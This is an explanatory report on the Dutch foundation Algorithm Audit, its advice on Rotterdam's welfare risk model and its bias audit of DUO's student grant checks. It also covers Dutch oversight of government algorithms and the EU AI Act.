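# Algorithm Audit: the Dutch foundation and its methods for judging algorithms

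## The foundation and the rules it works under

Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit foundation that tests algorithms for bias and publishes advice on how organisations may use them. Jurriaan Parie, a mathematician and data scientist, and Ariën Voogt, a philosopher, founded it in about 2021. Its office is in The Hague. The advice is not binding, so any influence it has must come from its reasoning and from the fact that anyone can read it. The best-known cases concern how Rotterdam selected welfare recipients for re-examination and how the Dutch education agency DUO selected students for checks on their grants.

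Algorithm Audit can be confused with the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state institution that examines central government's spending and also audits algorithms. The Court's 2021 framework for these audits, set out in *Understanding algorithms*, covers five perspectives (governance, model and data, privacy, IT controls, and ethics), and the Court tried it out on three algorithms. The Court has a statutory right to see the government's records, but Algorithm Audit has no such right and depends on owners who share their files or on documents that are already public.

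### How a postcode can discriminate

Much of the foundation's work concerns risk profiling, which means scoring or selecting people for checks based on characteristics that officials associate with errors or fraud. Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as ethnic origin or sex, which lawyers call protected grounds. A city that sent inspectors to people because of their ethnic origin would plainly break the law, but a rule that doesn't mention origin is harder to judge.

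A hypothetical city pays welfare to 1,000 people, half of whom have a migration background. Five hundred recipients live in a northern postcode, and 400 of them have a migration background. The other 500 live in the south, and only 100 of them have one. The city decides to check everyone in the north because earlier checks there found more mistakes. It therefore checks 80% of the recipients with a migration background and 20% of the rest, even though it never entered anyone's origin into a computer.

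Postcode is a proxy variable here, meaning a seemingly neutral characteristic that correlates strongly with a protected ground. The city's rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the city has no objective justification for it. To justify the rule, the city would need a legitimate aim, such as catching overpayments, and would have to show that selecting by postcode is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Such rules tend to fail the second requirement. If inspectors have always visited the north more often, they will have found more mistakes there for that reason alone.

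Removing proxies for protected grounds does not quite solve the problem. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) points out that every conceivable characteristic correlates with protected grounds to some extent. The statutes set no numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide how much correlation is too much. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit* gives postcode and the type of SIM card a person uses as examples of variables that the foundation's advice has ruled out because they act as proxies for ethnicity. These are judgements about particular cases, which a statistician could not have made from the correlations alone.

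### The Dutch background

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back years of childcare benefit, often over small administrative errors. Its risk model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague had ruled against SyRI, a system that linked data from several public bodies to flag people for possible fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

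According to NL Digital Government, the government launched the first version of a public Algorithm Register on 21 December 2022 so that citizens could look up which algorithms public bodies use. Since 2023, a directorate within the Data Protection Authority has coordinated oversight of algorithms and AI that put fundamental rights at risk, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. There is also an Algorithm Framework, which collects the requirements that public bodies have to meet.

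In October 2026 the central government's audit service published two studies, which Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises. The auditors looked at how eight national organisations, including the tax office and the benefits agency UWV, used the framework. Six of the eight had barely known it existed. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complicated. Only three organisations could largely show that their algorithm complied with privacy law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose.

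The findings on the register were little better. The auditors read 37 entries from ten organisations. Two thirds had nothing in the field for impact assessments, and the field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Half of the organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms bought from suppliers. These are small samples, and the auditors did not visit municipalities. But most organisations in a group that included the tax office had hardly heard of the framework, so a medium-sized town is unlikely to be doing better.

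The Data Protection Authority reported separately on the tax office in November 2026 and found that it fell short on ten of the twelve points checked. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the office could not show meaningful human involvement in decisions made with the help of algorithms, and did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. It had so far examined 3 of its 100 algorithms, according to the Trouw headline in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026). The government did not dispute the findings, and called the report sharp and clear in its covering letter to parliament, in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). A spokesperson for the tax office expected full compliance to take several more years.

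On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), drawing on the Volkskrant, reported that the benefits office, which now pays childcare benefit, still uses an algorithm in which the Court of Audit had found serious flaws in May 2025. It also reported that the algorithm is missing from the register, so parents cannot look up there how it works. Since 2022 the office has used the algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted. The Court was concerned that colleagues who hunt for abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. An algorithm built to help parents can therefore feed the sort of suspicion that caused the scandal.

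### Who runs it and who pays

So an outside auditor has plenty to do. Whether Algorithm Audit is well placed to do it depends on its people and funding.

Algorithm Audit is legally a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation with a board but no members or shareholders. The European AI & Society Fund's interview, which predates the adoption of the EU's AI Act in 2024, names three board members: Parie, who was also the director; Voogt, who was writing a doctorate in philosophy and theology; and Samaa Mohammad, a digital ethics specialist in industry. Parie had earlier validated AI systems in industry. EIPA's *Jurriaan Parie*, a speaker's profile from a European training institute for civil servants, says he left corporate consulting to work without a profit motive. By March 2024, Anne Meuwese, a professor of public law at Leiden University, sat on the advisory board.

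The grants are the best-documented part of the income. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public interest groups working on AI, has backed the foundation for years, and the fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) features the foundation's work on Rotterdam. The fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* announces a 2024 grant of €60,430 for the period up to December 2025. For the next grant, the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* lists €179,400 over two years, the second-largest sum in a round that ended support for ten other groups. The fund's *Grantee Database* dates other grants in that round to January 2026. With this money the foundation is to build a method for evaluating chatbots that mediate between government and citizens, and to convene an advisory commission on the ethical questions they raise.

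A second backer is the SIDN Fund, which belongs to the organisation behind the .nl internet domain. In SIDN's *Fair algorithms*, a profile online by June 2025, Parie says the fund attached no restrictive conditions and that the money went on office space, bookkeeping advice and software developers. The Dutch Interior Ministry is often named as a third backer, but without a published amount or year, so the evidence for that claim is weaker.

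The foundation also earns income from commissions, where a client pays it to examine a particular system or write a particular document. SIDN mentions work for a car-sharing company whose algorithms detect reckless driving from fast cornering and heavy braking. The foundation was analysing whether the detection and the company's response to it were fair.

Taking money from the organisation under examination has an obvious drawback, because the client chooses the auditor, supplies the data and decides whether there will be a second assignment. The client also frames the question, which matters more than people tend to think. An auditor asked whether a profile is biased may do honest and careful work without ever asking whether anyone needed the profile. Financial auditors have long worked under the same arrangement, but they need a licence and answer to a supervisor, while the Netherlands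 requires neither for bias auditors.

The founders say in the interview that private AI auditors should not dictate the norms for bias testing. Non-profit status frees the foundation from shareholder pressure, but it still has to pay its staff. It used its earlier grant to hire more full-time employees, whose jobs depend on further grants or contracts. Unrestricted funding helps because it lets an organisation turn down bad assignments, and publication helps because other experts can check the work. On its home page, *Building public knowledge for responsible algorithms*, Algorithm Audit commits to making its reports and software public. The real test of its independence is whether it has published findings that hurt a paying client, and the DUO audit is the place to look for that.

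### Open norms

The Netherlands already had courts, a regulator and a Court of Audit, but the founders set up Algorithm Audit because, in their view, the law consists largely of open norms. These are general standards that nobody has translated into instructions for a person building a model.

Meuwese and colleagues examine three principles of Dutch administrative law and conclude that all three are relevant but none settles a concrete dispute. An authority must prepare its decisions carefully, which includes using a suitable method, but this leaves open whether a statistical model is a suitable way to choose whom to check, and if so, which kind. An authority must also give reasons, yet it can explain an individual risk score only in statistical terms that even experts may find hard to understand. And it must act without bias, a principle that lawyers have mostly applied to officials with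 a personal interest in the outcome and seldom to training data.

The foundation also does not expect courts, legislators or the regulator to fill the gap. Judges depend on the cases that reach them, which have been rare, and they rule on whether a decision as a whole is lawful. Legislators, in the foundation's view, should not write rules about single variables. The regulator had promised to explain the norms but had done little to explain them as of March 2024. The foundation's remedy is "algoprudence", a public collection of reasoned judgements on specific algorithms.

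The three authors have an interest in the remedy they propose, since two run the foundation and the third advises it. Their diagnosis still holds up fairly well. It fits the audit service's 2026 findings, because those organisations had plenty of general guidance and did not use it. The complaint about the regulator is now dated, though, because by the autumn of 2026 the Data Protection Authority was giving the tax office quite specific answers, one of which is discussed below.

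### Putting the AI Act into practice

The EU's AI Act added more open norms. In September 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating it, Voogt (2023) asked in *Bottom-up algoritmes toetsen* what each of the coming duties for high-risk systems (risk management, unbiased datasets, a conformity assessment) would mean in practice.

The foundation's open-source AI Act Implementation Tool helps organisations determine whether those duties apply to them. The user first establishes whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. If the software does qualify, the user then assigns it a risk category. The Act bans a few practices outright. It places heavy duties on high-risk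 systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reclaim them. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and most of the rest have almost no duties. Systems on the high-risk list can be exempted if they do only narrow preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

The first stage matters more than it seems to. If an official writes down the rule "check everyone who moved house twice this year", that is not AI under the Act, but a model that learns much the same pattern from old case files is AI, and probably high-risk. A claimant who is inspected will not notice the difference, and discrimination law covers both. An organisation can therefore use a tool of this kind to learn which duties it has under one statute, but will learn very little about whether its selection is fair. The audit service had a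 similar complaint about the national Algorithm Framework, which it found strongly geared to AI and less to things like automated risk selection. The tool also relies on answers from the user, who has every reason to hope for a low category.

Local authorities are the natural audience for the foundation's work. Parie told SIDN that medium-sized municipalities face a daunting task in working out which European requirements come on top of the Dutch ones, and that the foundation designs procedures to make the requirements clear and checkable. It helped Amsterdam create resources to improve how the city documents its algorithms and how openly it reports on them. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, also chose the foundation for a two-year project to support equality bodies, which SIDN described as about to start. Equality bodies are public institutions that watch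 over equal treatment, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They increasingly have to judge AI in government with few technical staff.

The foundation also tries to shape the technical standards on which the Act relies. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI draft them at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so the drafters have considerable influence. Experts usually join this work through a national body. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), for example, describes how Luxembourg's committee gives its members access to European and international work. The Dutch body is NEN, and Algorithm Audit describes itself as a member of both NEN and CEN-CENELEC.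 In the interview, its board members say they want the standards to require a panel of stakeholders whenever somebody assesses an AI system for bias.

A seat on a committee shows that the foundation has access, but does not establish that it has influence. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), notes that all standards projects in progress are confidential, so an outsider can hardly trace a clause back to whoever proposed it. The foundation has a firmer claim in the Netherlands because it names a specific role in a particular text. It says it leads the process for a Dutch Technical Agreement, a lighter kind of document than a full standard. This is again the foundation's own account, and a Dutch agreement does not give anyone a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

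Meuwese and colleagues doubt that standards will make their kind of work unnecessary. The Act treats AI as a matter of product safety, so they expect the standards to be technical, and procedural where fundamental rights are involved. A generic standard cannot account for the circumstances of one city's welfare checks. Standards also cost money to read, which makes them a poor basis for public debate. This last objection is the weakest, and they add in a note that a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, from ten days before their article appeared, might change it.

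The European standard closest to the foundation's work is prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. Until the standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains no legal presumption.

Delays of this sort have led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The duties will therefore bind Dutch agencies' profiling models sixteen months later than planned. Discrimination law, privacy law and the principles of good administration still apply to those models in the meantime.

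To test whether selection by postcode disproportionately affects people with a migration background, an organisation has to know who has one, but European privacy law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin. The Act contains a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. As adopted in 2024, it let providers of high-risk systems use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, limit who can see it, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to more providers and to organisations that use AI, and kept the test of strict necessity.

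This exception does not cover selection rules that officials write by hand, because those rules are not AI. For them, much depends on the privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority. Monterie (2026) reported in September, in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, that the regulator had accepted in a letter to the Finance Ministry that the tax office may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data to check itself for discrimination.

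## Advice by committee: Rotterdam's welfare risk model

After an organisation has measured how its checks affect different groups, it still has to decide which differences it can defend. Algorithm Audit puts that question to a normative advice commission, a group of experts and stakeholders that it convenes for a single case. It calls the collection of published results algoprudence, which Voogt explains as "algorithms" plus "jurisprudence".

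### How a case becomes advice

Anyone can submit a case to the foundation. It picked Rotterdam's welfare model because the model was controversial, because other cities will face the same questions, and because journalists had obtained an unusual amount of documentation under freedom-of-information law. It then consulted those involved, including welfare recipients, the journalists, the city, its audit office and its ombudsman.

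The foundation used this research to write a problem statement, which describes the system and sets out the ethical questions that existing rules do not answer. It convened a commission, offered the members a fee and gave them the problem statement as the basis for a meeting. It then drafted advice based on the discussion and, after all the members had approved the text, published it under the case number AA:2023:02.

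The advice is numbered like a court ruling, but the resemblance is limited. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the published advice, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) note that non-binding ethical advice often goes beyond what the law requires. Nobody argues for the city or for the welfare recipients. A city that dislikes the outcome can't appeal, but it can ignore the advice. Appeal courts also correct mistakes and keep lower courts consistent, while algoprudence has to rely on its readers for that. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, the board members invite others to learn from the advice, challenge it and reuse it. Like Dutch judges, the commission publishes no dissents, so readers can't tell which points the members disagreed on.

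Besides the advice on SIM cards, the interview mentions advice on a disinformation classifier for Twitter. At the time, the foundation was also reviewing how the makers of an image-blurring algorithm tested it for fairness.

### What Rotterdam had built

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them every year to check that the payment still fits their circumstances. From 2017 to 2021 it chose many of these people with a machine-learning model built with the consultancy Accenture. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with the Dutch programme Argos, and spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the model file and the training data, which the city released by mistake. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance.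 Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people a year on average.

The model learned from the files of people the city had already investigated. Each file had a label showing whether the investigator had found a breach of the rules, but the label did not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. About half of these people had a breach on file, compared with around 21% of recipients the city had picked at random. The files included just 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores.

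To measure the effect of a single characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and compared the scores. They ran the same kind of test on every variable. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined characteristics, the model flagged a hypothetical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. The journalists couldn't check whether these scores were wrong, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations.

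The city's audit office had already warned in 2021 that variables about literacy and fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. The model also wasn't especially effective. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If a random draw of 100 recipients turns up 21 breaches, that suggests the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would face an investigation that finds no breach.

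Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and later gave up on a successor. The city explains in the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* that it could not rule out the use of information related to nationality or origin. It also says there that the algorithm did not process age or health status. However, the model file shows that it did process age, and the commission's list of Rotterdam's variables includes ADHD and visits to a psychologist.

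### What the commission decided

The commission had five members. Abderrahman El Aazani was a researcher at the Rotterdam-Rijnmond ombudsman, and Munish Ramlal was the ombudsman for the Amsterdam metropolitan area. Francien Dechesne taught law and digital technologies at Leiden, and Oskar Gstrein taught governance and innovation at Groningen. Maarten van Asten was an alderman in Tilburg whose responsibilities included finance and digitalisation. They met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023 and approved the text on 30 August. It was presented to Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister for digitalisation, on 29 November, according to Leiden University's *Algoprudence*. Rotterdam had not commissioned the work, so it had no influence over the advice as a paying client.

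The commission's main judgement is that a city may use algorithmic profiling to select people for re-examination, under strict conditions. How strict these should be depends on the purpose of the re-examination. A re-examination is formally distinct from a fraud investigation, which requires concrete evidence and a separate procedure, but people invited to one often feel accused. The commission would prefer a city to treat re-examination as a service that helps people correct their paperwork. It would then allow more variables in the profiling, because being singled out for help does far less damage than being singled out as a suspect.

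Cities would have to do more than send a friendlier letter to get this extra leeway. The members want them to treat a mistake primarily as a failure of the system, offer alternatives to digital forms and train officials to be less distrustful. They also suggest a small payment for people who cooperate. They doubted that re-examination already worked this way, so they judged the variables on the assumption that the check is strict.

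The commission does not resolve the problem that an official who is trying to help may discover an overpayment and still have to reclaim it. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors had led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. As long as that can happen, a city can't make the check harmless by changing its purpose.

### Seventeen variables

The members first considered a general rule that a city should judge people only on things they can choose, but found it unworkable. Nobody chooses their age, yet cities already exempt people over pension age from re-examination. People can choose their address in theory, but many have little choice in practice. The commission therefore weighed each variable separately. It asked whether the law forbids its use, whether it is a proxy for a protected ground, whether it has a sensible connection with incorrect payments, whether it records a fact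 or somebody's opinion, and whether the information changes too quickly to be reliable.

Six variables passed:

- age
- missed appointments with the city
- reminders to supply information
- participation in a programme towards work
- type of household
- the cost-sharing rule, which lowers the benefit of adults who share a home

The commission rejected eleven variables. Sex and postcode were the obvious ones. ADHD and visits to a psychologist are mental health data, which the law can also forbid using. Assertiveness and professional appearance depend on a caseworker's opinion. Work experience in a sector such as catering or construction is a poor guide because the job market changes from year to year. The other four were low literacy, number of children, the reason for an appointment and the means of contact, such as phone or email.

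A missed appointment does well on most of the tests. It is not a protected ground, and the city can verify it. The commission also saw a sensible connection, reasoning that a person who stays away without notice is not cooperating enough. The record becomes less informative with time, so a city needs to set a date for deleting it.

Low literacy has an even clearer connection with incorrect payments, since people who read badly make more mistakes on forms. But it also correlates strongly with origin, and the commission gave that correlation more weight for a strict check. The variable could be acceptable if a city wanted to find people who need help with their forms.

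However, the two variables are connected, because a person who can't read the invitation is more likely to miss the appointment and to need reminders about missing documents. A model that uses missed appointments and reminders will therefore partly reflect low literacy, which the commission excluded, and some of its correlation with origin. Household type has a similar problem. When the journalists tested the profile of a migrant worker, living with housemates in a district where most residents have a migration background was associated with higher scores. The commission knew that a variable can be a stronger or weaker proxy, but it set no limit on how strong a correlation an accepted variable may have and published no measurements for the six.

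### Explaining a selection to the person selected

The commission also rejected XGBoost, the technique Rotterdam had used. XGBoost is a widely used program for combining decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a person (is she under 30, does she live alone?) that ends in a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The program built them one after another, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and combined their numbers into one score.

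The members compared two explanations a city might give. With XGBoost, the city would have to tell a man that a certain share of the trees had selected him for his age and another share for his household type. With a simpler profile, it could say that he was selected because he is between two given ages and lives in a given type of household. He could dispute the second explanation by showing, for example, that he no longer lives with a partner, but to dispute the first he would have to question the statistics of hundreds of trees.

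An accurate letter about XGBoost would be even harder to understand than the sample. Each tree adds to or subtracts from a running total, rather than selecting or rejecting a person as the sample letter implies. The effect of a man's age can also depend on his answers to other questions in the same tree.

The commission recommends simpler methods such as logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight and adds up the results. Amsterdam built a welfare model with a technique in between, an "explainable boosting machine", which is a relative of XGBoost designed to be easier to interpret. It used only 15 variables, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the model's designers knew some of these might still be proxies. An explainable model can discriminate too, although outsiders have a better chance of noticing. A clear explanation also doesn't justify the selection. A recipient who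 is told "We selected you because you are 26 and share a flat" will understand the reason, but may reasonably ask why being 26 should count against them.

Profiles written by experienced officials are easier to explain, but El Aazani and colleagues don't consider them safe. Officials have prejudices, and they often defend their criteria with statistics anyway. The commission therefore wants cities to use several selection methods side by side, to rotate their profiles and to keep drawing random samples. Otherwise a heavily checked group can get higher scores and therefore still more checks.

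Rotterdam had used random samples and themed investigations alongside the model. A theme could be as crude as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city then fed the results of all three methods into the training data, which helped to make those data unrepresentative. Combining methods therefore does not break the feedback loop on its own. A city also has to keep the results from random samples separate and compare the other results against them.

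### Age, and the authority of five people

Age is the most questionable of the six accepted variables. The commission's argument from pensioners shows that a city may spare the old, but not that it may target the young. Rotterdam had almost no data on people under 27, so its model offers little evidence that they make more mistakes. In its reply to Lighthouse Reports, the city itself listed age, nationality and gender as variables that carry a risk of bias. Algorithm Audit later found no statistical support for using age in DUO's checks on students, though that was a different population. Accepting age is not strictly inconsistent, because the commission weighs relevance against risk for each variable and courts generally allow governments more room on age than on ethnic origin. But the published reasoning on age is thin, and a city that relied on it would need its own evidence.

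The advice is addressed to every municipality in the Netherlands and Europe, but it rests on one meeting of five people. Voogt has promoted this kind of work under the slogan of democracy instead of technocracy, and told SIDN that such questions should not be left to a handful of technocrats behind closed doors. According to the fund's interview, commissions include people subject to the algorithm and people who develop algorithms. The Rotterdam commission had two members from ombudsman's offices, two academics and an alderman, but nobody who sat as a welfare recipient or a developer. Recipients were heard only during the earlier research.

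The commission rightly calls its list of variables a suggestion and tells organisations to keep weighing each case themselves. Five informed people who publish their reasons are still an improvement on a data team that chooses 315 variables without publishing its reasons. The commission's conclusions would be more convincing if a second commission, with different members, reviewed the same variables and agreed.

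No known evidence shows that any municipality adopted the advice. Rotterdam had stopped using its model before the commission met, and the model's register entry, last changed in July 2024, does not mention the advice.

### The case for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) is the most thorough challenge to the commission's conclusion. It draws on 133 academic publications and calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as machine learning, whether or not an official makes the final decision. Amnesty wants public bodies to stop using such systems now rather than wait for legislation.

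Amnesty argues that nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so agencies substitute something they can count, such as past breaches. Those records include mistakes as well as fraud, and they depend on whom the agencies chose to investigate. Rotterdam's training labels had both faults. Amnesty also argues that removing proxies can't work, because inequality affects nearly everything a government records about people, such as living arrangements and missed medical appointments. The commission accepted two similar variables, household type and missed appointments with the city. Amnesty further objects that even an accurate profile treats individuals as suspects because of what other people did.

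Amnesty also criticises Algorithm Audit by name. The foundation tests whether a criterion correlates with misuse in a random sample. Amnesty objects that such a correlation doesn't justify using the criterion unless someone has explained why it would lead to misuse and properly tested that explanation. The foundation replies that its public standard for profiling requires a clear and substantive relationship between criterion and risk, but Amnesty answers that the standard never specifies what this means. The criticism also applies to the Rotterdam advice, where the committee members' own judgement was the only test of whether a connection was "reasonable".

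The best argument for the commission is that a city has to check somebody. At the rates above, Rotterdam would have to investigate 1,000 people chosen at random to find 210 breaches, but only about 670 chosen by the model. Finding the same number under a ban would therefore put some 330 more people who had done nothing wrong through a stressful procedure. Amnesty goes too far when it claims that a simple correlation is no meaningful guide to the likelihood of a breach, since the model finds 32 breaches where random selection finds 21. A ban that covers hand-written rules could also stop a city from giving priority to people who repeatedly fail to send in their documents, a criterion closer to individual conduct than to group membership.

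Amnesty leaves cities some alternatives. They can act on concrete discrepancies, such as a wage that an employer reported but the recipient did not. They can also simplify the forms and select recipients at random, which spreads the burden evenly instead of concentrating it on young people and people with poor Dutch.

The commission's conditions also weaken the efficiency argument. Rotterdam's model did modestly better than chance, using 315 variables and a powerful technique. A model with six variables and a simpler method would probably gain less, and the commission did not test how much less. If the gain is small, it does little to offset the remaining risk of discrimination, and a city would do better to draw names at random until it can show a larger gain.

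## The audit of student grant checks at DUO

In June 2023 journalists from the newsroom Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency asked lawyers about the students they had defended against accusations of misusing a student grant. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The published figure put DUO, the agency that pays the grants, under suspicion. People who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample of the accused, so the figure could not show how DUO chose whom to check. But the imbalance was large enough that DUO suspended its risk profile and checked only randomly selected students. DUO then hired Algorithm Audit to look for bias.

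### How DUO chose whom to visit

Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than students who live at home, so a student can gain by registering at a relative's address without moving there. From 2012 DUO looked for such cases using a process it now calls CUB (*Controle Uitwonendenbeurs*). Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of the foundation's two reports on the subject, describes the process most fully.

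The process began with a computer that gave every recipient a score between 0 and 180:

score = education factor × (age and distance points + moving points)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. If two students both had 100 points before this factor was applied, the one at the lowest vocational levels would score 120 and the one at a research university 80. The age and distance points came from a table that generally gave more points to students who were young and registered close to their parents. The moving points depended on the student's current age and their ages when they left home and when they moved to their current address. DUO sorted the scores into five risk categories, from very high to very low, and had a sixth category for students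 whose distance from their parents it could not calculate.

An official then went through the list for each region, starting with the highest scores. The list also showed names, dates of birth and addresses. The official removed some people, such as couples, single parents and residents of student houses, and did not have to follow the order of the scores. Officials had written instructions to look for students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, or in a home with little floor space per resident. Contractors visited the selected students, and their capacity determined how many students DUO could check. DUO then decided whether a student had misused the grant. If so, it could reclaim money and fine the student. The student could object to that decision.

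### What the first study could test

DUO asked for a statistical study of the whole process and a qualitative study of the profile. Algorithm Audit judged the profile by the standards of 2023, because DUO wanted to know whether it could use such a profile again. The study explicitly left open whether the profile was lawful, whether the process was discriminatory and whether anyone was to blame. The foundation had no data on students' origins at this stage. It chose not to use the share of residents with a migration background in each postcode area as a substitute, because students are not typical of their neighbourhoods.

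The foundation could still test whether the three criteria were related to misuse, using random samples of recipients that DUO and the government's audit service had drawn in 2014 and 2017. They had found misuse by 14 of 387 students (3.6%) in the first sample and 11 of 293 (3.8%) in the second. The foundation compared misuse rates between groups within each sample and checked whether the differences were statistically significant.

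The support for type of education was weak. In 2014 students at the higher vocational levels misused the grant significantly more often than students at research universities (7.5% against 2.4%), but no other difference between types of education was significant in 2014 or 2017. The support for age was also weak. The profile treated young students as the greater risk, yet in 2014 only one of the 139 students aged 20 or under had misused the grant. In 2017 the pattern was reversed, and one difference between two age groups was significant.

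The evidence partly supported using distance from the parents' home as a risk criterion. In 2014 investigators found misuse by 5 of the 21 students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but outside their postcode, and by none of the 137 who lived more than 50 kilometres away. But in the 2017 sample, none of the differences between distance groups was significant. That sample contained only vocational students, because from 2015 to 2023 new students in higher education could not get the grant. When the foundation looked only at the vocational students in the 2014 sample, it found no significant differences there either.

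These numbers are small, with only 68 vocational students in the 2014 sample, so a real pattern could easily have gone unnoticed. False alarms are also a risk, because nine distance groups make 36 pairs to compare, and a test at the 5% level will flag some differences by chance. Algorithm Audit reasonably asked for a larger sample. But the burden of proof lay with DUO, which spent years ranking vocational students by criteria that neither sample clearly supported for that group.

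The foundation also found that DUO had counted distance twice. Students at "0 km" (in the same six-character postcode as their parents but at another address) had 3.7 times the average risk score in 2014, but 8.3 times the average chance of being selected for a visit. The foundation blamed an overreaction by officials, who were instructed to look for students living near their parents even though the risk score already reflected distance.

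The two ratios don't prove that on their own. DUO checked only about 1.3% of recipients, and selecting from the top of a ranking turns differences in scores into much larger differences in selection rates. The written instructions are better evidence because they show that officials had orders to use distance again.

### What "effective" means

Algorithm Audit opens its summary by calling the profile effective and simple. It explains in a footnote that DUO uses "effective" for a method that finds more misuse than a random sample. By that definition the CUB process was very effective. In 2014 it found misuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected, almost eleven times the 3.6% found in the random sample.

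That matters to an agency that can make only a few thousand visits. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the score and the officials' choices. The random samples make it possible to separate the two roughly. In 2014, 7 of the 49 sampled students in the two highest risk categories had misused the grant, or 14%. An agency that picked at random from those categories would therefore have found misuse about four times as often as one that picked from everybody, and the officials' selection would account for the rest of the improvement. In 2017 the two highest categories contained 2 cases among 111 students, while the others contained 9 among 182. The profile seems to have been no use for vocational students, although the whole process still found misuse in 35.3% of cases in 2019.

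A high success rate for the process does not show that age, education or distance are valid criteria. The process can work for other reasons, so a bad criterion can stay in use for years.

The success rate also doesn't show whether the process was fair. Almost half of the students checked in 2014 had done nothing wrong, and the rate doesn't show who they were. It also leaves out the misuse that DUO missed. If 3.6% of the 248,649 recipients misused the grant, DUO found only 1,238 of about 9,000 people. Half of the cases in the random sample were outside the two highest risk categories, and students outside those categories were much less likely to get a visit.

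### Counting by origin

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data by combining DUO's records with its own information on where students and their parents were born. It returned only totals for groups of students, so the auditors could measure bias without learning any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals, which cover more than 300,000 recipients. The main figures cover everyone who received the grant on a given date, so they don't have the uncertainty of the small samples.

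The table shows how often each thing happened to students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin. A value of 2.0 means twice as often.

| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk by the profile | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selected by officials for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selected, among students labelled high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selected, among students labelled low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

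The profile's bias in 2014 came from education and distance, which were proxies for origin. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels but 13% at research universities. They also made up over 40% of recipients living within a kilometre of their parents but 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age reduced the bias, because these students were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points. If DUO had dropped age for lack of evidence and kept the other two criteria, the profile might have become more biased.

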